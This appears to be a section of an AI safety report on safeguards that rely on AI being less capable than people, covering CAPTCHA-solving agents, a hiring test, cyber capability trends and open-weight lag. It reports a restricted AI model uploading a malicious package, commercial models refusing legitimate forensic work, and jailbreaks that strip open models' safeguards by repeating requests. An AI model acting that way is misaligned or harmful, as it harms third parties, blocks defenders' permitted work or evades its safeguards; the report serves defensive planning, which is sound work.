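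A developer can avoid most of these problems by measuring attackers' success directly. It can keep one old model, with its safeguards unchanged, as a reference target and run each new attacker against it with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. If an attacker succeeds 10% of the time this year and its replacement succeeds 20% of the time next year, attackers have gained 0.81 on the log-odds scale, regardless of their MMLU-Pro scores. FAR.AI's cost per jailbreak is another direct measure, though it also changes with the price of using the model. Running the same attackers against the current product then shows whether its safeguards have kept up.

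## CAPTCHAs: how one gap closed between 2003 and 2026

CAPTCHAs have had the same purpose since 2003, which is to let people through and keep software out. The puzzles have changed several times because each design relied on something people did better than software, and software caught up. No other safeguard that relies on software being less capable than people has such a long public record.

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the premise as economic. The task should be easy for a person and expensive for software, so that anyone registering accounts or copying pages at machine speed has to pay for it. A CAPTCHA can therefore work even if some programs get through, as long as each success costs the attacker more than it earns.

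### Four designs

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, trace the history as a series of human advantages that disappeared:

| Design | What people did better | What removed the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Reading warped letters | Neural networks that read images, by the mid-2010s |
| Image grids | Recognising objects in varied scenes | Vision models trained on very large collections of pictures, by 2024 |
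| Logic puzzles | Following an instruction and reasoning about space, such as turning an object to match another | Language models that also read images, in 2025 and early 2026 |
| Interactive tasks | Keeping track of a changing page and acting on it accurately | Agents that operate a browser are now reducing it |

Researchers published an attack on a visual CAPTCHA in 2003, the same year as the paper that set out the idea of CAPTCHAs. Websites still used distorted text for years, partly because early attacks needed software and training data made for one design. A website could change its puzzle, and attackers would have to start again.

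General models removed that defence. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model can take in the picture and the written instruction as a person would, so it can attempt a puzzle nobody trained it on. The better models now solve the oldest design, the text code, easily. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in June 2026, and four read every text code correctly.

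### The puzzles of 2025

Open CaptchaWorld, a test from May 2025, has 225 puzzles of 20 types, mostly image and logic puzzles with a few that need dragging or holding. People solved 93.3% of them. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, according to results reprinted in *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The puzzles were already a weak safeguard by the standards of child-resistant packaging, since a cap that 40% of children could open would fail the child test.

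Nine months later, some of these types had stopped working. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that involved picking out an animal, and 80–90% of those that involved completing a line on a bingo board.

Other types stayed hard for longer. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues tested seven models on 18 of the 20 types. On eleven types the models averaged more than 40%, and even a 40% rate gives an attacker a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries. On six types they averaged below 20%, and better instructions hardly helped. Wang and colleagues recommended designing CAPTCHAs around the features that made these types hard, such as exact placement and counting. When they added both to the animal puzzle, leading models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

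Most of the six hard types did not stay hard. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*, made new puzzles of all 20 types and tested 200 of each on people, commercial models and a small model they had trained for the purpose. These are the results for the six types:

| Puzzle type | People | Best commercial model | Specially trained small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an object to match another | 100.0% | 70.0% | 94.5% |
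| Click icons in order | 97.5% | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| Mark the end of a path | 100.0% | 88.5% | 20.1% |
| Click the largest area | 97.5% | 37.5% | 60.6% |
| Add up dice | 83.0% | 22.5% | 7.3% |
| Select the squares containing an object | 73.5% | 12.5% | 10.4% |

Within about nine months of the earlier study, at least one model could solve four of the six types more than half the time. The pictures were new, so the comparison is rough, but requiring exact placement no longer seems a dependable way to block models. The two types that every model still fails are among the three that people found hardest. A website that used only those two would turn away about one person in five on the first try.

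Across all 20 puzzle types, people averaged 94.1% and the best single model averaged 71.7%. That is a gap of 1.8 in log-odds, compared with 3.0 for Open CaptchaWorld in May 2025 and the 3.58 required for a child-resistant cap. An attacker can also use a different model for each type of puzzle. Averaging the best model score in each row of the main results gives about 80%, which reduces the gap to 1.4.

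The "people" in this comparison were two annotators, so their scores are a rough guide to what the public could do.

### What special training adds

The small model, a nine-billion-parameter version of the open-weight Qwen3.5, scored 11.4% before training and 71.7% after Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained it on puzzles of the same 20 types. That was slightly better than the best commercial model they tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 69.2%.

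The rise from 11.4% exaggerates how much the model learned about puzzles. Before training, it averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically, but never scored above 0.5% on any of the other 16, which require the solver to press a submit button. Much of the training therefore taught it to finish by submitting its answer. Software that fails a benchmark badly for a reason like this can stop failing with very little progress.

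The model's training did not transfer well to unfamiliar puzzles. It solved 51.0% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld and only 20.0% of a set that includes designs used on real websites. An unfamiliar puzzle therefore still gives some protection against a specialised solver, until somebody trains a solver on it.

Improving the software around a model also helps an attacker, and a website owner who watches only for new models would miss the improvement. Sun and colleagues kept three older models unchanged and gave them a better agent design, which raised their success on Open CaptchaWorld from 20–25% to about 46%. Spending on model calls fell slightly, so the cost per solved puzzle roughly halved.

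Strong models can still get stuck on simple puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case from an Anthropic security report in which a restricted Claude model had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images so many times that the puzzle expired. *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (Slashdot, 2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5 and adds that it uploaded a malicious software package to a public database. The two accounts probably describe the same episode, in which case the CAPTCHA delayed the model but didn't stop it. On the odd-one-out puzzles in CaptchaArena, GPT-5.4 scored 16.5% and the small trained model scored 85.7%, two percentage points above the human score.

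### Puzzles built to defeat agents

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle around things agents do badly, rather than making the old puzzles harder. In some, a shape is visible only while it moves. Others require the solver to drag pieces into place or remember something that has left the screen. In February 2026, people with computing backgrounds solved 98.8% of the puzzles and the best agent, running GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, solved 5.9%, a gap of 7.2 in log-odds and twice what a cap needs.

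The gap is less secure than it looks. GPT-5.2 attempted only 135 puzzles and solved eight, so its true success rate could plausibly be between 3% and 11%. The designers also kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial batch and people solved more than 90%. A defender can reasonably choose puzzles this way, but the low scores then describe that winter's models, and the selection gives no reason to expect the next ones to fail too.

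A score of zero on one puzzle type isn't strong evidence either. Gemini 3 Flash solved none of 20 box-folding puzzles in the paper's main results, but the appendix reports a 10% solve rate for the same model on the same type.

More reasoning helped surprisingly little, raising Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 0.6% at the minimal setting to 3.2% at the high setting. Liu and colleagues also had another model read the code behind the puzzles and write one hint for each type, much like the demonstration in the child test for packaging. The hints doubled overall success to 6.4%, but practically all of the gain came from one type, which asks the solver to click on red dots as they appear. Success on that type rose from 15% to 100%. The other 26 types rely on something harder to overcome than the solver not knowing the trick, which was apparently almost all that protected the red-dot type.

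### What a solved CAPTCHA costs

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker pays c/p on average for each success. According to Liu and colleagues' project website, GPT-5.2 cost $6.02 a puzzle to run, which at a 5.9% success rate would be about $102 per success.

The $6.02 figure seems to be mistaken, because it divides GPT-5.2's total bill of $3,122 by all 519 puzzles in the full set, although the model attempted only 135. The bill works out to about $23 per attempt and $390 per success. Twelve independent attempts would cost an attacker about $280 and give a 52% chance of at least one success.

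Either figure is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, because an attacker would choose a cheaper model:

| Solver | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | $23 | 5.9% | $390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.66 | 3.0% | $56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3 cents | 3.2% | 39 cents |
| Hired people, on ordinary CAPTCHAs | 0.5–2 cents | 80–90% | 0.6–2.5 cents |

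The first three rows use the costs and success rates in the *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* paper. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded about half as often as GPT-5.2, at roughly a thousandth of the cost per success. Liu and colleagues conclude that attacking their puzzles would be "financially ruinous", but this is true only for someone who uses the most expensive model.

The cheap model needs about 31 attempts per success, so a limit on attempts would hurt this attacker more than a harder puzzle would. With three attempts, its chance of getting through is 9%. This assumes that attempts are independent, which is roughly right if the website shows a random new type of puzzle each time, but wrong for repeated attempts at one puzzle. The trained model in CaptchaArena solved about 70% of puzzles on the first attempt and 86% within five; if its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 99.8% within five.

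The last row comes from earlier measurements that Wang and colleagues cite. Businesses have long hired people to solve CAPTCHAs for paying customers, and any test that people can pass will let those workers through. Their price limits what any CAPTCHA can cost an attacker, even if software solves it badly. A million fake accounts would cost up to $25,000 at the hired workers' rates and $390,000 with Gemini 3 Flash on the new puzzles, so a sensible attacker would hire people. Puzzles that take longer would presumably raise the workers' price a little.

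Software had not clearly undercut human solvers on price by late 2025. Wang and colleagues estimated that solving one of the easier types of puzzle with a model cost under ten cents, which could still be several times what a person charges. A nine-billion-parameter model is much cheaper to run than the models they tested, so the comparison has probably changed. Some CAPTCHA-solving businesses already combine models with human labour.

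### What the puzzles ask of people

People took 31 seconds on average to solve the new puzzles, and the hardest type took two minutes. The participants had no time limit and were there to solve puzzles, so these times don't measure how many customers would give up halfway through a purchase. Some puzzles are also slow to load. One type sends an average of 9 megabytes of images.

The 98.8% comes from people with computing backgrounds. When Liu and colleagues gave the same CAPTCHA types to eight people without one, the success rate was 85.2%. Two of the eight had only primary schooling and did better than average. A participant in their eighties had the lowest score, 66.7%. The sample is tiny, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission also found, when it tried caps on older adults, that a capable panel's results overstated usability for everybody else. With the second group as the intended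 users, the gap falls from 7.2 to 4.5. That would still exceed the packaging minimum, although 85.2% would fail the adult test.

Making a puzzle harder no longer helps once software does as well as people. In CaptchaArena, the small trained model already scored at least as well as the two annotators on five of the 20 puzzle types, including odd-one-out and adding up darts. On the familiar grid of nine pictures, people scored only 65.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 64.0%, so a blurrier grid would lock out people and software about equally.

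People remain faster than general-purpose agents on complicated puzzles. High-effort models took between 16 and 77 minutes on some of Liu and colleagues' puzzles. On simpler designs, according to Rijo, software now passes faster than people. A short time limit on complicated puzzles could exploit the agents' slowness, but it would also exclude slow people, such as those using a magnifier or an unfamiliar device.

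### From ability to behaviour

Websites have responded by checking how visitors behave as well as what they can solve. A behavioural check records details such as the pointer's path and the timing of clicks, then estimates whether a person produced them, so a visitor can fail even after giving the right answer.

In the June 2026 tests in *HLL*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of puzzles on clean pages. Surrounding the puzzle with a realistic page and decoy buttons reduced that to 79.2%, and using harder versions of five puzzle types reduced it to 62.0%. The score dropped most when the test also examined the solving process, falling from 88.0% to 23.8% on the eight types with such a check. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the check on, at 45.0%. Finding the answer and entering it convincingly seem to be partly separate skills, because the model that was best at finding answers came third when the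 process was checked.

By October the advantage had shrunk. Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, tested newer models on nine of the types, with the process check, the decoys and the harder versions where available. They ran each model with an existing agent program and with one of their own:

| Model | Existing agent program | New agent program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1% | 46.7% |
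| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.1% | 75.6% |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. With the same agent program, GPT-5.4 solved one in nine puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved two in three. Neither model was a specialised CAPTCHA solver. The October settings differ from those in June, so the 45.0% and 80.0% results are not directly comparable, but the comparison within the table is fair.

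With the existing program, the check still rejected 13 of 90 attempts by GPT-5.5 that ended in failure despite having the right answer. The new program succeeded on seven of those 13.

Neither study shows how well a commercial detector would work. Both used a laboratory version with fairly simple rules, while a real service can draw on a longer history of each visitor and keep its rules secret. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* cites research in which touch behaviour alone was enough to tell agents from people, and other work that found behaviour more revealing than the browser's technical details. Wang and colleagues, however, cite programs that learned to imitate human interaction well enough to pass behaviour-based CAPTCHAs.

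More seriously, *HLL* omits a usability figure. Its main results do not include people, so readers cannot tell from them how many people the process check would reject. Someone who has a tremor or navigates by keyboard may move through a page very differently from the typical visitor.

Behavioural detection also relies on a capability gap, because a program can learn to move a pointer as a person would. But it depends less on whether programs can solve puzzles, and its secrecy helps, since an attacker who fails may not learn why.

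A website may show a CAPTCHA only when a visitor's traffic looks automated, so that a person flagged by mistake can still get in. Once software solves the puzzles as well as people do, bots can get in the same way. The website must then either rely more on the detector that flagged the visitor or ask for something other than a puzzle.

Some automated visitors also now act for legitimate customers. A perfect bot detector would block an agent that downloads an invoice for its user. Websites that serve these customers need to distinguish welcome visits from unwelcome ones, and neither a puzzle nor a record of pointer movements can do that.

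A website can instead ask for a credential from somebody who vouches for the visitor, such as a device maker or an organisation that has checked the person's identity. This is attractive because it doesn't test the visitor's ability. But people can lend their credentials to programs or rent them out, as they already do with their puzzle-solving, so a credential shows that somebody is answerable for the visit but only sometimes that a person is present.

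## Estimating when a gap will close and when to retest

Measuring a capability gap once shows whether a safeguard holds today. Measuring it again some months later shows how fast the gap is shrinking and gives a rough date for when the safeguard will stop being good enough. That date is often wrong by years, but it helps a tester decide how soon to test again.

### The procedure

The tester measures how often intended users and the excluded party succeed, then repeats the measurement with the same tasks and rules and whichever attacker is strongest by then. Each pair of success rates gives a gap in log-odds. If the gap was G₁ at first and G₂ after m months, the monthly fall is

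r = (G₁ − G₂) / m,

and the gap will reach the smallest acceptable value, G_min, after another

(G₂ − G_min) / r months.

With three or more measurements, the tester can fit a straight line to them and check whether the fall is speeding up. Two measurements can't show this, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

The tester should choose G_min before the first measurement and set it well above zero, the point at which the safeguard no longer separates the two groups.

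A sensible rule is to retest before half of the remaining time has passed. If the gap starts shrinking twice as fast right after a measurement, it will reach the minimum at the halfway point, and a tester who follows the rule will retest before then. A speedup close to that size is realistic, since the British government's estimate of how fast AI cyber skills were improving rose by about 70% between November 2025 and February 2026.

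### The CAPTCHA trend

CAPTCHAs are one of the few safeguards with two public measurements on similar tasks. The gap between people and the best agent was 3.04 on Open CaptchaWorld in May 2025 and 1.84 on new puzzles of the same 20 types in September 2026. It fell by an average of 0.075 a month over those 16 months. At that rate it would reach zero around October 2028.

A website owner would need to act much earlier. If the owner wants at least 90% of people and at most half of automated attempts to get through, the smallest acceptable gap is 2.20. On the straight line, the gap fell below this in about April 2026, five months before the second measurement, so sixteen months was too long to wait before measuring again.

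### Why the date is unreliable

The October 2028 date depends heavily on which result serves as the second measurement:

| Second measurement | Monthly fall | Gap reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Specially trained agent on the new puzzles (71.7%) | 0.075 | October 2028 |
| Best general model on the new puzzles (69.2%) | 0.067 | February 2029 |
| Specially trained agent on Open CaptchaWorld (51.0%) | 0.028 | Mid-2034 |

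The second row is a fairer comparison with 2025, when the best agent ran on a general model. The third row uses the older set of puzzles for both dates, with people's score from 2025, and this changes the result by almost six years. That comparison is still imperfect because Open CaptchaWorld has grown from 225 puzzles to 463. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the agent, warn that their score on Open CaptchaWorld is not directly comparable with published scores.

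Sampling error adds more uncertainty. Assuming people attempted each of the original 225 puzzles once, the 95% interval for the first row's monthly fall is about 0.04 to 0.11, which puts the date between early 2028 and late 2030.

The agents also had different controls. In 2025 they used browser software that often selects elements of a web page instead of clicking at exact coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues note that this software can't handle some puzzles that need fine movements. *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where the test's creators work, describes agents that chose the right spot and then repeatedly clicked a few dozen pixels away. Some of the measured fall may therefore come from better controls. Better controls help a real attacker just as much, but they can arrive in a single software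 update and need not keep improving at the same pace.

Special training can also improve a model a lot at once. The first stage of Zhang and colleagues' training raised their small model's score from 11.4% to 70.5%, partly by teaching it to submit its answers. That is a gain of 2.9 in log-odds, which would take more than three years at 0.075 a month. The training used 12,000 example puzzles and four graphics processors of a type first sold in 2020. The best attacking model available to a well-funded criminal barely improved, because a general model was already almost as good. But anyone who had tested only small, inexpensive models would have seen the gap nearly disappear.

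When every model fails a test, the scores can't be used to estimate a rate of improvement, and models could be nowhere near succeeding or one release away. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, its test of long cyberattacks, at the end of 2025. A few months later, the leading closed models began to solve some of it. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 36.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

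Testers can get earlier warning by including some easier tasks or by scoring partial progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) scores partial progress on its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that on one 32-step range, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished. A test that counted only complete attacks would have scored it zero. Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts.

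### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers, who make software run faster on AI chips, is a well-documented safeguard that the company had to keep replacing. Applicants receive a slow program for a simulated chip and try to make it run in as few clock cycles as possible. They are allowed to use AI, as they would at work, so the test has to distinguish those who add something to a model's work from those who just submit its answer.

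Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes three versions of a hiring test. The first version came out in early 2024 and gave applicants four hours. About 1,000 people completed it over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by leaving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. The test could still distinguish the best applicants, but the gap had closed for everyone else.

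Hume started the second version at the point where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. The redesign added features to the simulated chip and removed the work of dividing the program among several processor cores, which Claude had already solved. It also put less weight on debugging and writing a lot of code, and more on clever ideas for speeding up the program, but the test then covered less of an engineer's daily work.

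This version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached the pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped, apparently treating the chip's memory speed as a hard limit, as most people did. When Hume told it how low the cycle count could go, it found the trick that got around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score, which came from an applicant who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. The hint revealed only that a better answer existed, and an applicant could have learned that from anyone who had taken the test.

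Hume's first attempt at a replacement used a real problem from work at Anthropic, rearranging data in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think. Engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with this problem, so the model had probably seen plenty of similar examples in training. Anthropic instead adopted puzzles with a tiny, odd set of instructions, inspired by a series of programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried first, and colleagues less familiar with the problem could beat Opus 4.5 on the rest. Early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work, but Hume regrets losing the realism of the original.

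Both successful redesigns started just beyond what the best model of the day could do, so a safeguard designed this way may last for only one generation of models. Models much stronger than Opus 4.5 have come out since, so its failure on the third version is weak evidence that the puzzles still work in late 2026.

#### What the time limit does

People still had an advantage on the second version if they had enough time. These are Hume's figures for the same program, where fewer cycles are better:

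| Solver | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Best human performance | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | Not stated | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with software for extended work | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with software for extended work | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with improved software | Many hours | 1,363 |

The fastest human solution written with unlimited time was substantially better than any of Claude's. People therefore still had an advantage over long periods, but no longer had one at two hours.

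Anthropic had shortened the test from four hours to two because applicants struggled to schedule it, which delayed hiring by weeks. People typically spend about an hour understanding the problem. If they need that hour in either version, the shorter limit cut their working time from three hours to one. A model reads the problem much faster, so it loses a smaller share of its working time. Hume doesn't report how Opus 4.5 would have compared with people over four hours, but the shorter limit probably made Anthropic retire the second version sooner.

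A longer limit would be harder on applicants with jobs or children, who are less able to give up a whole weekend. Hume also considered banning AI, but a ban would have been hard to enforce. Another option was to require applicants to do substantially better than Claude alone, but Claude works so fast that they might have spent the two hours trying to understand what it had done.

In the last two rows of the table, better software and more time cut Opus 4.5's result by 8%, another case of progress without a new model.

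### How fast AI cyber skills are growing

Most testers won't have two good measurements of their own safeguard, so they need a general rate to plan with. The best-documented rates are for cyberattacks. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

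In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. A separate study by Lyptus Research, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. For software engineering, AISI calculates a doubling time of about 4.2 months from METR's results.

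The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, but less than threefold if it doubles every eight months. A two-year plan made in November 2025 would have needed revising within three months.

Soon afterwards, progress was faster than even the faster rate predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 to eight-hour tasks would take about five doublings, or nearly two years. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not quite the best cyber model of its day, and six tasks are few, but the difference is too large for these limitations to explain. Using different benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

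AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and it can't yet tell whether the new models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the test can't measure horizons much longer than that. AISI also limits how much text each model may process, because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

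Doubling times give some support for drawing a straight line in log-odds. METR assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, b, each time task length doubles. If the horizon doubles every D months, log-odds on any given task therefore rise by b/D a month. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. Two doublings in length lower its log-odds by 1.39, so b is 0.69. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, its log-odds rise by about 0.15 a month, twice as fast as the CAPTCHA gap closed. The slope changes when the doubling time does, as happened in 2026.

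Progress can also be far more abrupt than any of these rates implies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Institute's hardest cyber range, while the two newer models solved it in every run they completed.

### How far open-weight models trail the best

Once an open-weight model matches the leading closed one, an attacker can download and use it instead. The closed model's safeguards can therefore keep an ability out of attackers' reach for at most roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind. The safeguards may fail sooner if somebody jailbreaks the closed model or steals a copy.

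AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one of the same models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and also found it about four months behind on cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that its successor, GLM-5.3, trailed by slightly more. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

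| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Attacks on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | A combined score on cyber benchmarks | The best at the time | 6–7 months |
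| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Attacks on three newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The lag therefore isn't steadily shrinking on every measure. But open models can become much more dangerous even if the lag stays the same, because the closed models they follow are improving quickly.

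Forecasts based on the lag have been fairly accurate. In April 2026, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumed that Chinese models were about seven months behind and predicted that adversaries could match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos Preview by November "or sooner". GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June, three months earlier than predicted. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after its announcement. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of the somewhat stronger Mythos 5 by the time its weights came out in November, so the forecast for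 Mythos Preview was right even if GLM-5.3 fell short.

Open models' built-in safeguards offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks in AISI's tests, but complied when testers repeated the request a few times.

The lag on a benchmark may understate the lag in practice. Irregular found that the best closed models kept a clear advantage in the hardest tests, mainly because they work more reliably through a long attack and recover better from setbacks. Developers would still be safer planning for four months, the low end of AISI's range, than counting on extra time.

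### When to retest

A projected date is too uncertain to be the only reason for a retest, so a tester should also decide in advance which events will trigger one.

A stronger open-weight model should be one of them. Its developer often offers it as an online service before publishing the weights, which leaves a little time for testing. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared before the weights were released and found the model well below the latest closed models. A new version of an existing model can matter as much as a new model. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed the 32-step network attack in six out of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. It also solved a second range that the earlier version had failed.

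Developers should retest a safeguard within days of a published attack, because anyone can copy the attack. Zhang and colleagues released their CAPTCHA-solving model with 50,000 puzzles and their solutions. Any website that uses one of the 20 puzzle types in that release should test its puzzles against the model, regardless of the trend line. Publishing the safeguard itself has a similar effect. When Anthropic released its original hiring test as a public challenge, people could post solutions for applicants to copy and for later models to learn from.

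Price is easier to overlook, because a cheaper tool may be no more capable than the old one. It can still defeat a safeguard that relies on attacks costing more than they earn. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $12.50 a task with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The tester can write down the cost per success at which an attack would become profitable, and retest when the actual cost falls to within, say, three times that figure.

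Finally, testers should also retest on a fixed schedule, in case they miss an event or the attacker keeps a method secret. For safeguards against software, every three or four months seems reasonable for now, since AISI's doubling time and the shortest recent open-weight lag are both between four and five months. The interval should get shorter if those figures do. If a test costs too much to repeat this often, testers can run a small version with fixed tasks every quarter and the full version when the small one shows a change.

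### Retirement dates for cryptographic keys

Cryptographers have long set dates for retiring keys before anyone can break them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned for federal agencies to stop signing documents with 1,024-bit RSA keys at the end of 2010, then let them continue for three more years if they accepted the risk. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed discouraging the usual replacement, 2,048-bit keys, after 2030 and forbidding them, along with all larger RSA keys, after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also chose 2035 as the deadline for organisations to finish replacing RSA and similar methods, with interim deadlines in 2028 and 2031.

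These periods can be long because a small change to a key makes it enormously harder to break. Breaking a 1,024-bit RSA key takes roughly 2⁸⁰ steps, and a 2,048-bit key takes about 2¹¹². If attackers' computing power doubled every 18 months, they would need 48 years to make up the difference. No redesign of a CAPTCHA or a hiring test has added nearly that much time.

The 2035 date has a different basis. A large quantum computer could break RSA keys of any practical size, but nobody knows when one will exist. NIST chose a date anyway because replacing keys throughout a government takes many years, and waiting for proof would leave too little time. The owner of a capability-gap safeguard is in much the same position, with less time. Anthropic's second hiring test lasted about six months at most, so the owner of a similar test should set a retirement date within six months and start work on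 a replacement the day the test comes into use.

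## Deciding whether to keep, renew or replace a safeguard

When a capability gap is closing, a safeguard's owner can keep it, renew it, limit the harm once someone defeats it, or replace it with something that doesn't depend on skill. The owner can also combine these options, as drug makers do when they sell a bottle with both a child-resistant cap and a device that slows the flow of liquid.

The evidence will rarely be complete when the decision is due. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. In 2025, several AI companies acted early and added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

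### Keeping a weak safeguard

A safeguard that experts can defeat may still stop many other people. The removable refusals in an open-weight model are an example. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for when such removable safeguards are worth having. It compares releasing a model with its safeguards and releasing the same model with almost none. The advantage of including them is

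(δ × m − β × f × d + b₁ − b₀) / ρ + I₀ − I₁.

Here m is the yearly harm from casual misuse of the unguarded model, and δ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. Defenders have capability d, friction from the safeguards reduces it by a share f, and β converts that reduction into harm. The other yearly benefits of release are b₁ with safeguards and b₀ without. Dividing by the discount rate ρ turns yearly amounts into a total. I₁ and I₀ are the one-time losses from releasing copies that nobody can recall, again with and without safeguards. The formula leaves out sophisticated attackers because they can strip the safeguards and so benefit equally from either version.

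Commey supplies illustrative values for everything except β, which is set to 1 here. Deterred misuse is worth 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384 a year. Friction costs 0.13 × 1.50 = 0.195, and the other benefits are 0.06 lower with safeguards. That leaves 0.129 a year, or 0.37 after dividing by a discount rate of 0.35. Adding the 0.14 difference in one-time costs gives 0.51, so the safeguards are worth including. The units are arbitrary, so it is more useful to ask how far each assumption could move before the answer changed:

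| Assumption | Starting value | Safeguards stop being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of casual misuse deterred (δ) | 62% | Below 33% |
| Share of defenders' capability lost (f) | 13% | Above 25% |
| Harm caused per unit of lost defence (β) | 1 | Above 1.9 |

The first row is the most likely to change, because δ could fall quickly once somebody shares a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

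Friction can also be worse than an average suggests. Commey recounts how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an autonomous agent in July 2026. Its team wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models, with a vetted model on the defender's own machines as a fallback. According to Commey, no one has measured how often such refusals delay defenders.

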